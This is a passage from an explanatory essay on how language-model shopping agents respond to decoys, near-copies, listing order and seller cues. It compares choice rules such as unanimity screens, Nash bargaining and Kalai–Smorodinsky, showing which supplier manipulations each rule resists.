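where the small constant prevents division by zero. Suppose Jev gives R 60% and W 30%. If a new option takes a tenth of each share, L hardly moves. If it takes ten percentage points from W alone, L rises by about 0.4.

Jev also gives slightly different answers to identical calls, which can look like an effect of the new option. Rajput and colleagues therefore measured every menu twice and calculated

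(change in L)² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2,

where n₂ and n₃ are the differences between the repeated measurements with two and three options. Noise adds the variances of both measurements to the first term. The squared difference between two repeats is, on average, twice the variance of one, so the second term removes what the noise added. Averaging over texts and taking the square root gives the typical systematic shift.

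| Added option | Typical shift in log-odds |
|---|---|
| A label from an unrelated subject | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| A label similar to R | 0.26 to 0.31 |
| A label similar to W | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| A paraphrase of W | 0.43 to 0.52 |

The noise in these comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17. The figures come from texts on which R and W each had at least a 5% chance, where an added option can have the largest effect.

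A label similar to W moved the odds towards R by 0.10 on average, which is the similarity effect. Attraction would have moved the odds towards W. But W need not beat a similar label on every criterion, so the result does not show how Jev would treat a true decoy such as A−.

The paraphrase had the largest effect. R's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while W and its near-copy shared the rest. A supplier facing a model like this would do better to list near-copies of a rival's product than of its own. The opposite holds for an agent that picks at random among unbeaten options.

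Longer lists moved the odds further. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical shift was about 1.0, and accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option cut the shifts to 0.02 or less. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary method.

These shifts matter for the unanimity rule because the proof that a beaten option stays beaten when options are added assumes fixed scores. Suppose a model supplies the second evaluator's scores after reading the whole list. If a new listing lowers A's score from 5 to 3.9 and leaves A− at 4, A no longer beats A−.

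### Shopping agents and seller cues

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in a simulated online shop. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in its cart. The researchers varied the order of the pages and added nudges to some of them, such as a line calling the product a best seller. Thirty people also made the same kind of choice 50 times each.

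The table shows the percentage-point change in a product's chance of being chosen. In the matched pairs, both products had the same price and rating.

| Chooser | Seen first, ordinary pairs | Seen first, matched pairs | Nudged, ordinary pairs | Nudged, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17 | −5 | +13 | +53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | −24 | +37 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −47 | +31 | +56 |
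| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +93 | +1 | 0 |
| People | +4 | not tested | +10 | not tested |

Order and nudges generally mattered more when price and rating could not settle the choice. In those cases, most models favoured the product they saw second, so a supplier cannot assume that the first position is best.

Some of the nudges carried real information. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", for example, is a price cut, and an agent that ignored it would serve its user badly. The human order effect was also too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

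The models' use of prices and ratings suggests a ranking more than a gap in their preferences. Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 30 points in ordinary pairs and by 93 when the ratings were equal. An agent that compares ratings first and prices second can rank any two products that differ on either, so it looks undecided only when both are tied. Telling the agent what its user cared about also changed its choices sharply. When it was told that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the nudges lost nearly all their effect.

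A choice rate cannot show how strong a nudge is once the agent picks the nudged product nearly every time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, instead raised the price of the product with the cue until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is its share of choices when it costs a fraction g more than its otherwise identical rival, the cue's price-equivalent is

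the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

They ran 113,472 trials on language models, balancing the order throughout, and then applied the same method to Jev. These are the results for headphones:

| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% | 0.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
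| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the rival's listing expressed the same fact as a return rate of one in ten buyers. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the "9 out of 10" version 72% of the time and the product with scarce stock 95% of the time. Scarcity is the stronger cue by choice rate, but the price premium it can support is only about one-fourteenth as large.

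A price-equivalent depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as on the cue. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Nova Micro still chose it 44% of the time, so even a weak cue could have a large price-equivalent for that model. The same method gives a price-equivalent for the first slot of at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B.

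A half share does not establish indifference either, because an agent that always takes the first product listed will choose each product half the time if each is listed first equally often, whatever the products are.

A supplier can use cues to change the evaluators' scores, which it cannot do by adding or withholding options. For example, if a seller's sentence raises the second evaluator's score for E from 1 to 3.5, E beats S and passes the unanimity rule.

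### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports simulations in which assistants deal with competing businesses. Every model tested favoured the first proposal it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. The weakest bias was GPT-4.1's in a task about hiring a contractor, where it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A business's place in the search results mattered much less than the order in which proposals arrived.

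An inertial agent also accepts the first offer that beats its default, but it keeps considering offers, so it never ends with an option that another offer beats. An assistant that stops after one proposal buys A− if A− arrives before A, which gives businesses a reason to compete on response time instead of price or quality.

First offers can also influence the terms of later ones. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the opening offer varied widely from run to run, and agents on both sides anchored on it. Agents on the same side did so partly because they had to improve on the standing offer. Agents on the other side could start anywhere, but their opening offers still clustered around the first one.

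### What choices reveal about preferences

Most of these experiments make the model choose an option, so they cannot directly reveal gaps in its preferences. Buchanan and Foster's "completeness" score measures only how reliably a model answers with one of the listed letters.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains what a consistency test can establish. In one version, a model repeatedly divides a budget among goods at different prices. If its choices reveal, directly or through a chain of choices, that it likes bundle x at least as much as bundle y, then x must never have been strictly cheaper than y when the model chose y. The choices pass this test exactly when some utility function on which more is better explains them all.

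Passing a consistency test doesn't show that the model has a complete ranking. Many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices, and an agent with incomplete preferences can also produce those choices if it breaks ties consistently. Suppose an agent cannot rank B against A or A−, but always takes A over B and B over A−. Its choices fit the complete ranking A over B over A−.

Failing does not prove incomparability either. Andrews counts a violation when a model answers the same problem differently after the wording changes. A model with a complete but wording-sensitive ranking would fail for that reason alone.

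In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for several rankings inside one model. They repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair from lists of 50 items and say which joke was funnier, whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which city was larger or which isotope had the longer half-life.

Their first test uses a condition that any single ranking with independent noise must satisfy. If an agent picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then it must pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. An agent that consults one of the running example's evaluators at random violates this condition. It always picks A over A−, and picks A− over B half the time, so it should always pick A over B, but it does so only half the time.

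In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than a single noisy ranking could explain. Holding the prompt and the order constant did not remove them. They then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, drawn at random. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 in Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 in DeepSeek-R1 14B.

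The factual tasks give a reason for caution about treating these rankings as evaluators. It also took about 4.9 rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, and since cities have only one true order by size, the extra rankings there must reflect errors or shortcuts, not competing values. In the researchers' checks, the fitting method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer. And drawing a ranking at random is a different rule from unanimity, because it would swap S for E half the time, whereas an inertial agent would never do so.

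### A small-improvement test for language models

The small-improvement test could separate indifference from incomparability more directly. The experimenter first finds two options that the model chooses about equally often, whichever is listed first, then slightly improves one of them. The model must reliably choose the improved version over the original; otherwise, it may not have detected the change. The experimenter then tests the improved version against the other option.

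If Gemma 4 31B has a complete ranking, Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that an improvement worth two points on the fitted utility scale should raise the log-odds by about 3.

| Comparison | Indifferent model | Model that cannot rank the pair and picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Original against rival | 50% | 50% |
| Improved version against original | 95% | 95% |
| Improved version against rival | 95% | about 50% |

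If Llama 3.1 8B were indifferent, the same improvement would raise its choice rate only from 50% to 52%. The test would therefore provide almost no information about that model unless the improvement were much larger.

Real results could fall between the two columns. A model may compare similar options more accurately than different ones, and so recognize the improvement over the original but misjudge how the improved option compares with the rival. The experimenter should therefore increase the improvement step by step and record how large it must be for the model to choose the improved option over the original, and over the rival. In the running example, any gain on both scores is enough to beat A, but A must gain more than four points from the second evaluator to beat B.

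The test also needs a pair of options on which the model's choices vary, because a tie-breaker that always favours A looks like a strong preference for A. Changing which option the model already holds may distinguish the two, since an inertial agent keeps whichever option it has.

### Agents told or trained to leave gaps

A designer can also state incomplete preferences and ask a model to apply them. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B could tell when stated preferences don't settle a question. All four did much worse on unsettled questions than on settled ones.

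When neither of two bundles was better item by item, the models nearly always chose the one with the best single item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. Their responses rarely included a note that ranking bundles by their best item was an assumption.

With partial rankings, the models made different mistakes. Gemini and Claude often ranked pairs that the stated preferences left open, sometimes by counting how many options each one beat. Decoys exploit this habit because adding A− gives A one more win and B none. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call a pair incomparable when a chain of preferences connected it. Under the strict-dominance rule, that mistake would keep an agent at its default when it should act.

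Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini recognise open questions, but led Claude to choose it when the question was settled. An experimenter who adds a "neither is better" option to a menu has to check for the same side effect.

None of the experiments described here used an agent trained to leave some pairs of options unranked, as Thornley's shutdown proposal requires, or one that acts only when separate evaluators agree. In the closest experiment, Buchanan and Foster instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a single utility function of their choosing, which ranks every pair. The model learned the intended attitude to risk almost exactly.

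Learning the utility function did not make the model stable across menus. When the training targeted little else, the index for adding a worse third portfolio fell from 0.92 to 0.36 for one target and 0.59 for the other, partly because the trained model responded more strongly to every difference between portfolios. When the training also penalised changes in the odds, the index rose to 0.95 and 0.80, respectively.

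An agent trained to have gaps in its preferences would need its own menu tests, and separate evaluators within the agent would make the results easier to interpret. The experimenter can show the agent S, A and B, then add A−, E or a near-copy, and record every evaluator's scores and the final choice. If the scores of the original options change, the evaluators are responding to the menu. If those scores stay the same but the choice changes, the cause is the rule that turns scores into a choice.

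## Choice procedures that resist steering

A designer can keep unanimity as a safeguard and still give the agent a fixed way to choose between A and B. The agent first discards every offer that does not beat its default, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the evaluators' scores. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give these results in the running example:

| Option | Beats S? | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
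| S (3,3) | default | 3.0 |
| A (9,5) | yes | 7.4 |
| B (5,9) | yes | 6.6 |
| A− (8,4) | yes | 6.4 |
| E (12,1) | no | 7.6 |

The agent takes A. It would take E on weighted scores alone, but the screen excludes E, so the agent uses the weights to choose between A and B. Adding A− or any other decoy leaves A's score at 7.4 and B's at 6.6.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a model of this kind to describe people who favour what they already have. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, derive it from simpler axioms. For a menu M and a default x, their agent picks

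argmax of u_1(y) + … + u_k(y) over the y in M with u_i(y) ≥ u_i(x) for every i.

Multiplying the first evaluator's scores by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4 turns this into the example above. If the number of options is finite, an agent's choices fit the formula for some list of criteria if and only if they satisfy three axioms. The first rules out decoys by requiring the agent to choose as consistently as one with a complete ranking, as long as the default stays the same. The second says that if the agent would leave the default for an option, that option becomes its only choice once it is the default. The third says that a default that loses to every alternative doesn't affect which alternative the agent picks.

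The main drawback is that the agent now has a complete ranking of everything that passes the screen. Someone has to choose the weights, and A wins whenever the first evaluator's weight is above one half. The result also depends on units. If the second evaluator multiplied all its scores by ten, B would win under the same weights.

Fixed weights also favor lopsided options. An option that scores (10.8, 3.2) has a weighted score of 7.76 and displaces A, although it is barely better than S for the second evaluator.

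The screen makes the agent refuse some good deals. Lederman's consumer, for example, still refuses both fruit trades when they are offered separately. Without the screen, the consumer would accept both, because four apples for two oranges scores +1.6 under the weights and four oranges for two apples scores +0.4.

Gambles can also get past the screen. Suppose the supplier hides A and offers a gamble with a 70% chance of E and a 30% chance of B. Its expected scores are 9.9 and 3.4, so it beats S, and its weighted score of 7.3 beats B's 6.6. The agent therefore accepts a 70% chance of ending up with E, which it would have refused if offered E alone. Screening every possible outcome instead of the average prevents this, but the agent then refuses any gamble that could turn out badly for one evaluator.

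### Who sets the default

If a supplier replaces the default S with a worse one that scores (2,0.5), E passes the screen and then wins with 7.6. A better default can also steer the agent. If it scores (4,6), only B passes.

The order of offers matters again if each accepted offer becomes the new default. An agent that starts at S and accepts A− will then refuse B, although B has the higher weighted score. If it keeps screening offers against S, it switches to B. As long as it can swap freely, it then reaches the same result in any order, and it cannot cycle because every swap raises the weighted score. The screen should also stay unanimous, since a supermajority screen combined with a moving default lets a supplier make the evaluators worse off one at a time.

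A designer must also decide what counts as approval when an evaluator is unsure. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. Both put the probability of some event between 0.2 and 0.8. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 if the event happens, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 if it doesn't. The status quo gives both 0. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform has an expected payoff of +10 for Ann if the probability is 0.8 and for Bob if it is 0.2. Yet their combined payoff from the reform is −40 whether or not the event happens.

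A screen that rejects an offer only if some evaluator is sure it is no better would admit this reform. Kurata and Nakamura call such agreement spurious. They prove that a group that always respects spurious agreement must, in most cases, ignore all but one member's tastes. Requiring every evaluator to be sure that the offer is better avoids this problem.

### Nash bargaining from the default

The agent can avoid fixed weights by treating its evaluators as two parties who will be left with S if they cannot agree. The solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 picks the option with the largest product of gains over the default, here

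(u_1 − 3) × (u_2 − 3).

A gets 6 × 2 = 12, B gets 2 × 6 = 12, and A− gets 5 × 1 = 5. E is excluded because it leaves the second evaluator worse off than S. A and B tie whether or not A− is on the menu, so the decoy has no effect, but the agent still needs a tie-breaker.

Nash assumed that the parties could also agree on lotteries over the options. Nakada and Nakamura (2025) drop that assumption in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*. They note that the bargaining rule satisfies Sen's properties α and β, so adding a decoy cannot break a tie.

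Ranking options by the product does not depend on either evaluator's units. Multiplying the second evaluator's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. But the sizes of the gains must be meaningful, because a gain of 6 counts for three times as much as a gain of 2. Fallback bargaining needs only rankings, as de Clippel and Eliaz point out, but adding decoys can change its choice.

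Nash's rule favours balanced offers, unlike fixed weights, which favour lopsided ones. The near-copy A′, which scores (8.9,5.1), has a Nash product of 12.39 and beats both A and B, but an option scoring (7,7) would have a product of 16. Competing suppliers therefore gain by making their offers more balanced.

However, the rule is more sensitive to the default. Raising S's first score from 3 to 4 gives A a product of 10 and B a product of 6. The same change makes no difference under fixed weights, because A and B both still pass the screen.

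Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects that when the agent can toss a coin, Nash's rule can rank the toss above both of its possible results. An even chance of A or B has expected scores of (7,7) and a product of 16, which is higher than the product for A or B alone. In standard expected-utility theory, a toss is worth the average of its two results, so it can't be worth more than both.

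A supplier could exploit this. Suppose the agent holds A, and the supplier offers to replace it with a coin toss between A and B, minus 0.1 points on each evaluator. The product of the expected scores is 3.9 × 3.9 = 15.21, so the agent accepts. After the toss, whichever option it gets has a product of only 11.21. A second toss with the same deduction raises the product of the expected scores to 14.44, so the agent accepts again and loses another 0.1 points on each evaluator. Restricting the agent to listed options, with a single final tie-break, prevents these losses.

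Nakada and Nakamura also offer a way to keep some incompleteness. The agent can raise each gain to a power that reflects the evaluator's weight, multiply the results, and let one option beat another only if its product is higher under every weighting in some range. Suppose the first evaluator's weight runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A and B remain incomparable, but A now beats an option scoring (6,6), which unanimity alone could not rank against it. A's product is between 3.1 and 3.9, while the other option's is 3.0. Nakada and Nakamura prove that for every rule in their class, there is a single weighting whose choices are always among the options the rule accepts. The agent can use that weighting to break ties without making its choices vulnerable to decoys.

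### When an extreme option changes the scale

Nash's rule can give one party less when the menu improves. In an example from *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), adding possible outcomes moves the solution from (0.7,0.7) to (0.8,0.65). Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975 to rule this out. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as the default.

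A short menu may contain no option with equal shares, so a natural adaptation takes the option whose lower share is highest. When the menu is S, A and B, each evaluator's largest available gain is 6, and A and B tie. A− does not change those maximums, so it has no effect. If the supplier adds an extreme option that scores (10,3.2), it passes the screen and raises the first evaluator's largest gain to 7.

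| Option | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 33% | 86%, 33% |
| B | 33%, 100% | 29%, 100% |
| Extreme option (10,3.2) | not offered | 100%, 3% |

The tie breaks in favour of A, because A's lower share is 33% and B's has fallen to 29%. Adding an option that scores (3.2, 10) instead would break the tie in favour of B. Neither addition affects the choice under Nash's rule or fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because both rules select neither added option and don't rescale the other scores. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also independent of the evaluators' units, but its scale depends on the best scores on the menu, so the supplier can change the scale by choosing what is on the menu.

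### Tossing a coin

A coin can break the tie that Nash's rule leaves between A and B. Peitler accepts this use of a coin because the toss decides only between options the agent considers equally good, and adds that it limits what a biased arbitrator can do. The toss also prevents a supplier from learning the result in advance by testing the agent.

However, the agent must toss the coin only once for each menu. If it tosses again whenever the same menu reappears, A's supplier can withdraw the menu each time B wins and resubmit it. The chance that A wins at least once in five tosses is 31/32. The agent can prevent this by remembering the first result and keeping to it, much as remembering refused offers blocks some money pumps.

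Near-copies are harder to deal with. Adding nine near-copies of A raises the chance of getting A or a copy to 10/11, as it does with random picks among unbeaten options. The agent can group similar options and choose a group at random. If it groups any two options that differ by less than half a point on both scores, A and its close copies count as one, and B's chance returns to one half.

A seller can defeat that grouping by adding a chain of options between A and B. Nine options spaced evenly from (8.6,5.4) to (5.4,8.6) differ from their neighbours by only 0.4 on each score. They link A and B into a single group of eleven, and the seller, who owns ten of the eleven, again has a 10/11 chance of making the sale.

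Rounding every score to a whole number and grouping options with the same rounded scores stops the chain from merging everything. But the listings still fall into five groups, and B's chance is only 1/10. Still, the seller now has to supply products that really differ to get this result, rather than trivial variations on A.

### Waiting and searching

An agent that can swap freely can accept an offer and keep looking. If acceptance is final, the agent may do better to wait until it has seen the whole menu. Suppose A− is available until tonight, A will become available tomorrow with probability p, and the agent stays at S if A doesn't come. Waiting has an expected score of 3 + 6p on the first evaluator and 3 + 2p on the second, while A− scores 8 and 4. The first evaluator therefore favours waiting only if p is above 5/6, and the second only if p is above 1/2.

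In between, the evaluators disagree about whether to wait, so the agent's preferences about when to choose are also incomplete. Giving the evaluators weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would settle the disagreement at p = 0.77. If the rule requires unanimity instead, the designer needs a deadline that the supplier cannot change.

Waiting also produces a longer list. In the limited-attention model of Dean and colleagues, a longer list makes the agent more likely to overlook A and keep its default.

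None of the procedures described so far can choose an option that the supplier has left out, so the agent has to search for it independently. Suppose the agent holds A−, and searching lowers its score by k points on each evaluator and finds A with probability q. Finding A would add one point on each, so the search is worthwhile if q is greater than k. With a 25% chance of success, the search is worthwhile if it lowers each score by less than a quarter of a point.

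Under unanimity, the chance of finding B does not justify a search, because the first evaluator ranks B below A−. A search can still reveal the second half of a split deal before the first half lapses, but it is no safeguard if the same supplier decides what it returns.

### Five conditions that no rule can meet

The scoring rules above all have to put the evaluators on a common scale somehow, and a theorem explains why each pays a price for it. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, consider rules that turn several individuals' preferences into a ranking of the options on a menu and of lotteries over them. They prove that no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

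- Rationality: on every menu, the ranking is complete and transitive and treats lotteries as expected-utility theory requires.
- Strong Pareto: if every evaluator likes x at least as much as y, the rule ranks x at least as high, and strictly higher if any evaluator strictly prefers it.
- Anonymity: exchanging two evaluators' preferences leaves the ranking unchanged.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking does not depend on how the evaluators compare options outside the menu.
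- Menu independence: removing options does not change the ranking of those that remain.

The first two conditions require the rule to use a weighted sum of the evaluators' utilities, a result that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi in 1955. But expected-utility theory does not fix the unit of each evaluator's utility, so a rule that treats the evaluators equally needs a common scale. The ranking changes with the menu if that scale is based on the options on the menu, and depends on things outside the menu if it is based on other options.

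| Procedure | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, with or without random picks | Rationality, because it leaves pairs unranked |
| Screen, then weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Anonymity, and also rationality, because it prefers a gamble on E and B to B while refusing E |
| Nash | Rationality, because it prefers a coin toss to both results |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Rationality, for the same reason, and menu independence |

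Waiting and searching don't appear in the table because they change what is on the menu, not how the agent ranks it.

Peitler and Schlag keep the first three conditions and weaken one of the other two. They use an example of five kindergarten children to illustrate the case for considering options outside the menu. Four of the children would get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, while the fifth would die under the first plan and recover under the second. If only preferences between the two plans count, the first wins by four to one. We can see how little the extra toy matters only by comparing the plans with other possible outcomes, such as the death of one of the other four.

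Both of their rules rescale each evaluator's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add them up. Menu-contingent utilitarianism uses the best and worst options on the menu, so it violates menu independence. Setting-contingent utilitarianism uses the best and worst of all options possible in the setting, so it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Under the menu-contingent rule, an added option can change the ranking of the others only if it extends some evaluator's range. Adding A− to the menu of S, A and B extends no one's range, so A and B remain tied. Adding the extreme option (10,3.2) does extend a range, and B then scores 1.29 to A's 1.19. The same option favoured A under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so a supplier needs to know which rule the agent uses before adding an option.

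The setting-contingent rule does not respond to the menu. If the setting consists of the five options in the running example, the ranges are 3 to 12 and 1 to 9, so B gets 1.22 and A gets 1.17 whatever else is on the menu. The rule is equivalent to using fixed weights of about 0.47 and 0.53, so a designer might also use it to set the weights for the screened procedure. It still needs the screen, because it ranks E above S.

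Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where they think a fair compromise depends on what the parties can actually achieve. They recommend the setting-contingent rule for policymakers, who often face one decision after another and need to be consistent. An agent that buys from a supplier is bargaining in a sense, but the setting-contingent rule suits it better because the supplier controls the menu. The designer must fix the ranges in advance. If the agent updated them from the options it saw listed, an option scoring (3,25) would stretch the second evaluator's range and put A ahead of B by 0.83 to 0.56.

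The theorem does not apply when the scores already share a meaningful unit. If both evaluators value each option in pounds, for example, the agent can add the amounts. Peitler recommends the plain sum in such cases.

### Which procedure closes which lever

The table assumes that S remains the benchmark, that the agent can swap freely, and that the supplier cannot change the evaluators' scores. A fixed rule breaks ties, except under random picking. "Removal" means hiding an option that the agent would have rejected. Hiding the option it would have chosen works against every procedure except a successful search. "Bundling" covers splitting a good deal into parts that the agent refuses one at a time.

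| Procedure | Decoy | Removal | Near-copy | Order | Bundling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no screen | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed, but the agent takes E |
| Screen, then fixed weights | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Nash, listed options only | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky or menu-contingent rule, with screen | Open if it changes a best score | Open if it changes a best score | Open if it changes a best score | Open | Open |
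| Random pick among unbeaten offers that beat S | Closed | Closed | Open | Open if the agent picks before the list ends | Open |
| The same, with near-copies grouped | Closed | Closed | Closed for close copies, open for chains | Open if the agent picks before the list ends | Open |
| Added step: wait for the full menu | No change | No change | No change | Closed | Closed if the agent considers combinations |
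| Added step: independent search | No change | Closed for options it finds | No change | No change | Closed if it finds the other part in time |
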